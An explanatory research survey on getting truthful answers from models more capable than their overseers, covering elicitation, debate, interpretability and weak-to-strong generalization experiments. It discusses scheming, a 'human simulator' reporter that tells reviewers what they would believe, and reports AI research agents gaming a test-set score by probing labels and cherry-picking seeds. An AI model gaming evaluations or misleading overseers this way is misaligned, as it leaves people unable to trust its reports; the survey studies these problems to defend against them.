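# The conditions under which eliciting a model's own knowledge, debate and interpretability pay off for alignment

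## Three ways to get true answers from a model nobody can check

AI alignment aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In the standard method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more frequent. This works well when raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but they often cannot when the model knows more than they do. Researchers have proposed three ways to get true answers in that situation. Elicitation trains the model to draw on what it already knows when it answers. Debate has two models argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Interpretability examines the model's internal workings instead of relying on its answers.

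### Why human ratings stop working

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a programming assistant. Suppose a model writes a million lines of complicated code and its developers ask it whether the code is safe to run. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 2,800 hours to read the code once. Even then, they might miss a security flaw, since a flaw can lie in how two distant parts of a program interact.

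Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, would treat the question of whether the code is safe like any other. People compare several answers from the model and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The code's actual safety is not an input to any of these steps. A rater who has looked for a flaw and found none will prefer the answer "the code is safe", whether or not it is true, and training will reinforce that answer. Collecting more ratings averages out random mistakes but doesn't help with a flaw that every rater misses.

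*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and the model can imitate the demonstration. People can't demonstrate others, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body, but they can judge the result. RLHF covers both kinds. For a third kind, such as checking that a million lines of code are safe, a person can't judge the result even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to spot.

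Code changes of this size already happen. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another. The change added more than a million lines in 11 days. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, did not read them all. He relied on an existing test suite with a million individual checks, and on separate instances of Claude that saw only the changed code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. The result is encouraging, but this task was unusually easy to check because the old version of Bun defined what the new one should do, and the tests recorded much of it. A program written from scratch has no earlier version to compare against, and a test suite finds only the failures that somebody thought to test for. The reviewing instances help only if they report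 what they find, which is in doubt when a model is more capable than its overseers.

### What each approach needs

Elicitation assumes that a capable model already represents the answer somewhere. Burns and colleagues reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The training labels then don't need to teach the model how to judge code. They only have to indicate which of the many things it represents the developers want it to report. Developers can train on easy questions with reliable labels, train on hard questions with flawed ones, or use no labels and search for answers that are consistent with each other. Jan Leike's *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes the aim as getting a model to generalize the concept "truth" from questions that humans can answer to questions they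 cannot. But other concepts, such as "what a human would say", fit the same labels. Elicitation therefore works only if truth is salient in the model, meaning that training finds it more readily than the others.

Debate leaves the labels to a human and tries to make the human a better judge. It is one form of scalable oversight, the family of methods that strengthen the supervisor's judgment, often with help from AI. In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a judge picks the winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. If one debater claims that the million lines are safe, its opponent can name a faulty function, and the judge only has to examine that function. Something like this happened in the Bun project, where a reviewing instance pointed to memory that the program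 would release twice, in code that had passed the compiler. But a dishonest debater can also name a sound function and make it look suspicious. Irving and colleagues therefore base their case on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. Debate needs this honesty advantage, meaning that a debater arguing for the truth must win more often than an equally capable one arguing for a falsehood.

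Interpretability does not need the model's cooperation in the same way, because researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They look there for features, patterns that correspond to concepts. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. For the code, researchers might train a probe on the model's activations for programs with and without known vulnerabilities, then apply it to the activations for the new million lines. A probe that scores well on the known programs may still have picked up the wrong feature, such as one for code that looks careless to people. The method depends on legibility, meaning whether researchers can find the model's features and match them correctly to concepts that people understand.

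### Latent knowledge and honesty

What a model "knows" here means its *latent knowledge*, which is what it represents internally about a question, whether or not its answers reflect it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to humans. Some sequences leave the diamond in place. Others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the video looks just as good. To predict that second video correctly, the system must somehow take the tampering into account, so its information about the tampering is latent knowledge.

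*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats knowledge as latent relative to the person who asks. Knowledge can be latent even when that person has access to everything the model does. In one of the paper's examples, a drone streams its laser-scanner readings to a human operator, who sees every data point but can't interpret them, while the drone's software infers the shapes of the objects around it. The million lines of code are a similar case, because the developers have every line but whether the code is safe is still latent for them.

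Getting at such knowledge is a matter of honesty, which is distinct from truthfulness. Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define the two, together with a third property, by conditions on every statement S:

- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Truthful: if the system states S, S is true.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful by definition, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. A model that is merely honest can still give false answers. If it wrongly believes that the code is safe, it will say "safe". Even perfect elicitation therefore yields only the model's best judgment, and the quality of that judgment depends on the model's capability. *Representation Engineering* (2023) points out that an ordinary accuracy test does not show whether a model gave a false answer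 because it lacked the knowledge or because it had the knowledge and asserted something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) therefore measures honesty by establishing a model's belief separately and comparing its statement with that belief instead of with the facts.

All this assumes that a model has beliefs. Evans and colleagues thought it unclear whether one could ascribe any to the language model GPT-3. The MASK researchers see growing evidence that current models hold beliefs in a useful sense. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France, for example, will use that fact in related tasks as well as recite it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more cautious. It grants that interpretability can sometimes determine what a system assesses as true, but treats honesty as "operationally undefined" where researchers have no such insight. Checking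 whether elicitation has produced an honest model may therefore require some of the insight that interpretability is supposed to supply.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues then consider training the system to answer questions. The vault's developers would add a component, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation, and train it on situations so simple that humans are sure of the right answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training.

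The *direct translator* translates the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the reporter looks up which point holds the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. In the simple training situations the person is always right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces). If the labels contain even one human mistake, the simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake. Their answers differ later, when the system finds a way of tampering that no human would notice. Asked about the million lines of code, a direct translator reports the flaw that the model has represented,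 while a human simulator reports that the code is safe, because a reviewer would believe so.

Friedl and colleagues have formalized this worry by proving that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the model's behavior can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem doesn't establish how often training would in practice produce an honest reporter rather than one that simulates a human reviewer. Elicitation may still work well if the model's own picture of the facts is salient, meaning that training can pick it up much more easily than a simulation of the reviewer.

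### Measuring how much a weak supervisor recovers

Nobody can yet run the experiment that matters, with humans supervising a model far beyond them. Burns and colleagues replaced both parties with stand-ins. A small model plays the human supervisor and labels the data, and a large model, the student, trains on those labels. For comparison the researchers also train the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

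$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}$$

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels 72%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, then the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. Training on the weak labels recovered three fifths of the gain that correct labels would have given. A student that copies its supervisor, errors included, scores 0. Such a student is like the human simulator, except that it imitates a small model instead of a human.

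PGR is still the usual measure. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to score methods that AI agents had devised. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap. Accuracies of 60%, 63% and 65% also give a PGR of 0.6, for a gain of three points. Measuring the ceiling also requires correct labels, which don't exist for the questions that motivate the research, so PGR can only be calculated on questions that somebody could check.

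### Alignment difficulty as a set of conditions

The three approaches depend on different conditions: elicitation needs truth to be salient in the model, debate needs honesty to have an advantage, and interpretability needs features to be legible. Treated as yes-or-no questions, these conditions give eight combinations, and two of them can be equally hard for alignment but call for different work. People often discuss the difficulty of alignment on a single scale, such as one with ten levels, which hides this difference. If truth is salient but nobody can decipher the model's features, elicitation succeeds and interpretability fails. If truth is not salient but honest debaters reliably win, developers should put their effort into debate. The answers can also differ between subjects within one model (code may be easier than long-range forecasts) and change from one generation of models to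 the next.

The approaches are partly substitutes. Leike observes that either scalable oversight or generalization from weak labels could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly. The value of elicitation therefore depends on the other approaches as well as on its own condition, because it adds most where debate and interpretability fall short.

The conditions also do not vary independently. Burns and colleagues warn that many alignment plans that look different rest on "heavily correlated assumptions". The clearest shared threat is scheming, in which a model deliberately misleads its overseers to pursue its own goals. Burns and colleagues assume for their own plan that the model they start from is not scheming before any further training. In a LessWrong post on weak supervision, Ansh Radhakrishnan says it is unclear how anyone could be very confident that generalization techniques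 work on a scheming model, though he does not consider this problem fatal.

### What "weak-to-strong generalization" refers to

Researchers use the term "weak-to-strong generalization" in different ways. For some it is a method. Radhakrishnan describes it and scalable oversight as two approaches to the same problem. Scalable oversight makes the supervisor stronger, while weak-to-strong techniques make the student generalize properly from a supervisor who stays weak. Leike likewise lists ways to combine the two. For others it is a small-scale model of the problem, in which researchers can try out any method. EleutherAI, a research group, describes the setup as simulating flawed human supervision of a superhuman model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the weak teacher and strong student a "proxy for scalable oversight", using "scalable oversight" to mean the whole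 task of aligning models smarter than people. Burns and colleagues can be read either way, since they introduce their experiment as an analogy but, in an appendix, count weak-to-strong generalization among the techniques for aligning a model.

How one defines weak-to-strong generalization affects how one reads a result. Wen and colleagues allow methods "with or without leveraging generalization", which makes sense if the setup is a test bed. A high PGR (performance gap recovered) may then have nothing to do with the student's latent knowledge, so it is weak evidence that truth is salient to the student. Even when generalization did produce the score, the result applies to human supervisors only to the extent that the small model's errors resemble human ones. The term is least confusing as a name for the outcome, in which a strong model becomes more accurate than the weaker supervisor whose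 labels it trained on. Elicitation is then the method that relies on this outcome, and training a large student on a small teacher's labels is an experiment to find out when it occurs.

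## How a model can outperform the teacher that labelled its data

A student model trained on labels that are often wrong can still end up more accurate than the teacher that produced them. At least two rules fit such labels: "give the true answer" and "give the answer the teacher would give". The teacher rule always fits at least as well as the truth does, because the labels are the teacher's answers. But training starts from what the student already represents and changes that in small steps, rather than searching every possible rule for the best fit, so it reaches some rules much sooner than others. The result depends on whether the truth or the teacher's mistakes are easier for that student to learn.

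### A toy case with 1,000 questions

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 750 right. A quarter of the questions are long. Suppose also that the student already represents the right answer to every question from its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate that the developers want the right answer.

If a teacher labels 1,000 questions and gets 250 wrong at random, nothing about a question predicts whether its label is wrong. A student that learns the true answers matches the other 750 labels. To match all 1,000, it would also have to memorize which questions the teacher got wrong, which takes about 800 bits of information and doesn't help with new questions. No rule that applies to new questions predicts the teacher's labels better than the truth does, so the best the student can do is give the true answer a probability of 75%. Because that is more than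 half, the student always picks the right answer and scores 100%, even though only 75% of its training labels were correct.

Now suppose that the teacher gets every short question right and every long one wrong. Its accuracy is still 75%, but the rule "give the true answer, and reverse it if the question is long" matches all 1,000 labels. This rule is hardly more complicated than "give the true answer", and it also applies to new questions. A student that learns it scores 75%, the same as its teacher, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.

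| Rule the student might learn | Labels matched, random errors | Labels matched, errors on long questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 750 | 750 | 100% |
| The true answer, reversed on long questions | about 625 | 1,000 | 75% |

The student can still learn the truth when the errors are on long questions, if it starts with a strong enough preference for it. In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, the labels are stronger evidence for the teacher's heuristics, but the student has a higher prior on the truth. Enough data can outweigh any such prior. With 20 labelled questions, five of them long, a preference for the truth might survive, but it is much less likely to survive 250 reversed labels. A student can beat its teacher only while it predicts the teacher's labels imperfectly. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, simply fitting the weak labels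 should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues tested which rule the student learns in practice. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, trained only to predict text, with training compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. For the language tasks, they turned 22 public datasets, on subjects such as science, common sense, ethics and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. They trained the small model on correct labels for half of each dataset, then used it to label the other half for the student.

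They also tried two harder tasks. In chess, the student had to find the best first move in a puzzle after training on 50,000 puzzles labelled by a small model. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a human labeller had preferred, using data from ChatGPT's training. Students beat their teachers in almost every pairing, but by very different margins.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a larger student | What raised the PGR |
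|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | above 0.2 even for very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | higher | a loss that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 for narrow gaps | lower | a chain of intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | little change | extra training on the conversations themselves |

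On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. The reward-modelling result is the most worrying of the three, because RLHF relies on a reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

The fixes were specific to each task. In chess, the PGR was high when the gap between teacher and student was narrow and low when it was wide. Having the small model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught a larger one still, helped there. The same chain did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modelling. For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model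 had received the same extra training. The extra training plausibly helped because the student started closer to the concept it had to learn.

One reason to discount the language results is that questions much like the test questions probably appeared in the models' pretraining data. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples did about as well as training on many of the tasks, so the knowledge was not hard to elicit. Burns and colleagues therefore also tested image models. The teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, and the students were two DINO models, which had learned from pictures without any labels. The smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7% (a PGR of 0.58), and the larger one reached 64.2% against 74.9% (a PGR of 0.42). Weak labels could therefore elicit knowledge that had never been stated explicitly to the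 student, at least for recognizing objects.

### The confidence loss

Plain training pulls the student towards the teacher's label on every question, including those where the student's own answer is better. Burns and colleagues added a term that pulls it towards its own answer:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes" on question x, and f_w(x) is the teacher's. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1, with the cutoff t chosen so that half the predictions in each batch round up. The weight α sets how much the student's own prediction counts.

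Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0. Plain training moves the student towards the teacher's 0.7. If the student's rounded answer gets a weight α of 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, and the student moves slightly further towards its own "no". The researchers raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, so training began with the teacher's labels alone and gradually gave the student's own answers more weight.

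With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small. It also requires knowing roughly what share of the answers should be "yes", which is easy for balanced yes-or-no questions but hard for most other tasks. And because it reinforces whichever answer the student already leans towards, it helps only when that answer is correct, as it usually was for the largest students on these tasks.

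### How far students copied their teachers' errors

Students learned some of the teacher's errors. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, the student's accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have given a PGR 0.15 higher than training to the end on the language tasks, and about 0.05 higher on reward modelling. Early stopping of this kind isn't usable in practice, because finding the best point requires correct labels. The confidence loss removed much of this overfitting on the language tasks.

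Agreement between student and teacher can also reveal copied errors. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the teacher's errors on at least 10%. Burns and colleagues found that under plain training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. But larger students shared fewer of their teacher's errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when data is limited.

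This explanation implies that the kind of error matters as well as the number, and Burns and colleagues tested that. They flipped as many correct labels as a real weak model would get wrong. In one version they flipped labels at random, and in another those of the longest questions, much as in the toy case. The PGR varied enormously between versions, even though their labels were equally accurate. Students fitted the errors on long questions much faster than they fitted a weak model's natural errors. With random flips, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

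A smaller experiment separated the two kinds of error more cleanly. The student was a linear classifier that took a language model's internal features as input. When the teacher was the same kind of classifier but had access to only some of those features, the student could reproduce the teacher exactly and barely improved on it. When the labels were equally accurate but their errors were random, the student was far more accurate than its labels. In a third version, the researchers added random errors to the labels from a teacher limited to 300 features. The student removed the added errors and came close to the teacher's original accuracy, but it kept the teacher's own mistakes.

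### When copying the teacher is easy

The test that matters most for alignment made the teacher trivial to imitate. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question saying whether the writer thought the proposed answer was correct, using the teacher's label as the writer's opinion. The student had the same knowledge and trained on the same labels as before, but it could now predict each label perfectly by reading one word of the prompt. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

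The student's knowledge isn't enough on its own to produce weak-to-strong generalization. In the original experiments, the student tended towards correct answers partly because the teacher's errors were hard to reproduce. GPT-4's pretraining gave it no particular practice in predicting how a much smaller model would misjudge a science question.

Pretraining on human text gave GPT-4 practice in predicting people. The text is full of human opinions, including mistaken ones, and a model that predicts it well has to represent what people believe. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at this, and warn that their own results may therefore be too optimistic. If human raters supervise such a model, it could use its prediction of what a rater would say about as easily as it uses a word in the prompt, which is the human simulator problem again. Raters also tend to miss the same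 subtle flaws, so a model could learn their errors as easily as it learns errors on long questions.

The comparison is inexact because reading a word from the prompt takes almost no computation, while predicting a reviewer's verdict requires some model of what the reviewer would notice. A more capable model may also have a clearer grasp of the truth, which would make the truth easier to elicit. Nobody knows whether this grasp or the ability to predict reviewers improves faster. Larger students have been found to copy fewer errors, but their teachers were small models, not people, so the finding doesn't answer the question. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders label data for the strongest available models to see whether the results look similar with human teachers. Until someone runs such an experiment, a high PGR with a small model as teacher is best read as an upper estimate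 of what human labels would achieve.

### What the theory says about noise and bias

Much of the theoretical work since 2023 is about what keeps a student from fitting its teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations by what they assume: that the student has more capacity than the teacher, that it has stronger or different regularization (a penalty that favors simpler solutions), or that training stops before it has absorbed the errors. But Burns and colleagues tried several standard kinds of regularization on their language models and found no significant improvement.

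One well-known result ties the gain to disagreement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives it in this form, and credits the idea to Charikar and colleagues (2024):

$$\text{student error} \le \text{teacher error} - (\text{misfit} - \varepsilon)$$

The misfit is the average discrepancy between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder that is small in favorable cases. If the teacher's error is 0.25, the misfit is 0.15 and ε is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.25 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.15.

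The functions the student can represent form a region, with the truth somewhere inside it and the teacher's function outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher. If the region has no dents or holes, that point is closer to the truth than the teacher is, and the distance between student and teacher, called the misfit, measures the gain. If the teacher's function instead lies inside the region, the nearest point is the teacher itself, so the misfit and the guaranteed gain are both zero. Writing the teacher's label into the prompt has this effect, because the student can then represent the teacher's function.

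The bound is less useful for alignment because it generally assumes that the truth lies within the student's region. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* points out that such analyses also don't explain why the student usually has to be larger than the teacher. A large misfit doesn't prove success on its own, because a student can disagree with its teacher and still be wrong.

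*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds the same division between noise and bias as the 300-feature experiment, in an analysis of linear regression with very many variables. The student inherits the teacher's error one for one in the directions it learns, and its gain comes from filtering out the teacher's noise in the remaining directions. Anything the teacher systematically misses limits how well the student can perform.

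A student's gain over its teacher can be large under the right conditions. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simple two-layer networks in which the stronger model is a wider one. For a certain smooth target, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so, ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.01 becomes a student error of 0.0001. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or vanish.

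Systematic errors remain hard to overcome. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies such errors in both the teacher and the data, for instance when the teacher relies on a background feature that usually accompanies the right answer. It proposes training the student on the teacher's labels, then again on only the examples where the student is most confident. Like the confidence loss, this gives the student's own predictions more influence relative to the teacher's labels.

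### What pretraining has to supply

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a language model student's own leaning, which may decide whether it beats its teacher, comes from pretraining. They tested hundreds of checkpoints (snapshots saved during pretraining) from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their teachers, but students from later ones succeeded, with a fairly sharp transition between the two.

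Their mathematical model may explain why. It represents the truth as a single direction in a space with very many dimensions, and learning as turning the student's direction towards it. A student that starts in a random direction is almost at right angles to the truth, and with a realistic amount of data it fails to learn even from correct labels. Pretraining can place it close enough to learn from weak labels. The proof guarantees this only for a student that starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, depending on the type of network, but in simulations about 50 degrees was sometimes close enough. The student's accuracy improves at first, then stalls at a level determined by the teacher's bias.

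In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) ask how training finds a concept that the student knows only vaguely. They model a reward as a sum of separate tasks, each depending on one direction θ in d-dimensional space. For each task, pretraining has taught the student a small subspace, of dimension s, that contains the direction, but not the direction itself. This is a reasonable way to formalize latent knowledge. The teacher is a small network specialized in one task. The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely in the subspace for that task, the teacher scores them, and the student trains on a transformed version of the scores.

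They prove two things about this procedure:

- A fixed share of the student's neurons for the task line up with the right direction after a number of examples on the order of s^{3/2}. The number depends on the size of the subspace the student already knows, and not on the much larger d.
- The student keeps its features for other tasks, provided that those tasks occupy enough neurons or carry little enough weight in the reward.

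Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, with inputs drawn from the whole space, needs far more examples and can overwrite features that resemble the new one. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a subspace of 128, neurons that started reasonably well aligned reached an alignment of about 0.95 (1 is perfect) within 10,000 steps, while ordinary fine-tuning had not converged after 20 million.

The theorem is weaker support for elicitation than the paper's title suggests. It requires a teacher that is already nearly right, with an error no larger than about 1/√s, or around 0.09 for a subspace of 128 dimensions if one ignores constants. It also doesn't guarantee that the student's alignment error falls below the teacher's. The student surpasses the teacher in the sense that it learns the task while keeping other abilities that the specialized teacher never had, whereas Burns and colleagues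 meant higher accuracy on the task itself. The theorem's setup also includes no systematic teacher error that the student could learn in place of the truth, so it leaves out the competition between rules that made the PGR collapse in the prompt experiment. The proof covers only the first layer of a two-layer network, idealized random inputs and reward functions of a symmetric shape. It does show that vague prior knowledge can make a concept easier to find, mostly because the student can use that knowledge to choose where to query.

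### EleutherAI's replication

GPT-4's weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the original experiments exactly. EleutherAI used open models instead, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. On four of its 25 datasets every model was almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was positive on all of the other 21. The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's models or code.

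The proposed improvements replicated less well. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average benefit was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This doesn't necessarily contradict Burns and colleagues, who also saw little benefit with models of that size. EleutherAI then tried having the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself, and using probes on the student's activations to correct or discard suspicious labels, but neither helped consistently.

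EleutherAI's explanation is that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, part of the gap between the student and the ceiling is knowledge that the correct labels add, which no elicitation method could recover. Because the results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI also concludes that even when a model generalizes correctly, someone has to verify this using a signal more reliable than the labels it trained on.

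### AI agents search for better methods

AI agents achieved the highest PGR reported so far. Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as teacher, Qwen3-4B-Base as student and a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. This task is close to reward modelling, on which Burns and colleagues had reached a PGR of only about 0.1 with plain training.

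Several of the best methods rely heavily on what the student thinks before it has seen any of the teacher's labels. One, with a PGR of 0.78, works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the two replies.
2. Estimate how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each question, from signs such as the teacher's confidence and how stable the student's answers are.
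3. Combine the two with Bayes' rule, so that the student's view counts for more where the teacher looks unreliable.
4. Train the student on the resulting labels, then repeat the estimate with the trained student and train again.

Another method, which scores 0.93, first uses a probe to look for a truth-like direction in the student's activations without labels. It then gives more weight to the examples where the probe and the teacher agree.

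The score of 0.97 probably overstates the achievement. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect choosing methods by their results on the test set. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label, or trained with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score best. On the math questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

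Results on new data are better evidence. On other subjects, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 for math and 0.47 for code, the latter about double the human result. A second method reached 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues then tried the four-step method above on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They had tried only one simple way of asking the model for its preferences, and they suspect that a better one might work.

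Both disappointing results have a similar explanation. The method that failed on code relied on the untrained student's predictions, which were much weaker for code than for math. On Claude Sonnet 4, the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Methods like these get around the teacher's errors by relying on the untrained student's predictions, so they can only work on subjects where those predictions already clearly favour the correct answer.

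## When truth is the concept a model finds most readily

An untrained student's predictions can be weak because it doesn't know the answers, or because nothing in the question or the labels brings out what it does know. The second is a matter of *salience*, which is how readily training or search finds a concept in a model, compared with rival concepts that fit the same data. The comparison matters because a model may represent accurately whether code is safe, and training may still find "code that a reviewer would pass" first.

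### Three stand-ins for salience

Researchers can't observe salience directly, so they use proxies, the simplest of which is prompting. If a model answers correctly when given only the question, or the question after a few examples, then eliciting the concept takes no additional training. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong tests, only the largest models did well when prompted this way. The researchers conjecture that similarity between the questions and the pretraining text helps prompting more than it helps training, so a good prompting score may partly reflect familiarity with such text.

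A linear probe gives a second measure. It leaves the model as it is and fits a weighted sum of the activations to correct labels. If such a simple classifier is accurate, the concept corresponds to something like a single direction in the activations. The OpenAI team compared probes on the model's final activations with finetuning, which adjusts the model itself:

| What the researchers trained | Average accuracy |
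|---|---|
| A probe on the original model, with correct labels | 72% |
| The model on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
| The model on correct labels | 82% |

Finetuning on the flawed labels closed 60% of the gap between the probe and full finetuning, since (78 − 72) / (82 − 72) = 0.6. Training can therefore make the truth easier to read off, even when the labels are flawed. The researchers suggest first using weak labels to make the concept more salient, then looking for it with a simple probe. In their test, though, the probe still had correct labels to learn from.

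The third stand-in for salience is the amount of training a concept needs to emerge. On this view, a concept that emerges after ten examples is more salient than one that takes ten thousand. The OpenAI researchers likewise expect eliciting a salient concept to require little change to the model.

These measures don't always agree. Prompting brought the largest models close to finetuned ones on many tasks, yet a probe trained on correct labels fell ten points short. More seriously, all three measure how accessible the truth is to someone who already has correct labels, and none measures how accessible rival concepts are. Defining the salient concept as whichever one training finds wouldn't solve this, because "elicitation works when truth is salient" would then be true by definition and predict nothing. A useful definition would need a measurement of both the truth and its rivals that researchers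 can take before training. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" lists "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" as an open problem.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines the coherence of a set of answers as their joint likelihood under the pretrained model. This could serve as a definition of salience, although the paper does not present it as one. A coherent set has a short description length, meaning that someone who has the model can write it down in few bits. Suppose that the true answers to 100 questions take 30 bits and the answers a typical person would give take 20. The typical person's answers are then 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as likely under the model as the true ones, and a search for coherence will return them.

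The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available for this purpose because it most closely approximates the process that generated the data. For language models, that process is largely people writing, so a prior that follows their writing closely may well favour the mistakes they share.

### Contrast-consistent search

A year before the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in a model's activations without using any labels. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features share, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has five steps:

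1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the most prominent difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Train a linear probe that converts each activation into a probability that the statement is true.
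5. Answer each question by averaging the probability of "Yes" with one minus the probability of "No".

The probe minimizes this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the one for "No". The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term favours confident answers by getting smaller as the lower probability approaches zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers scored both readings and reported the better one.

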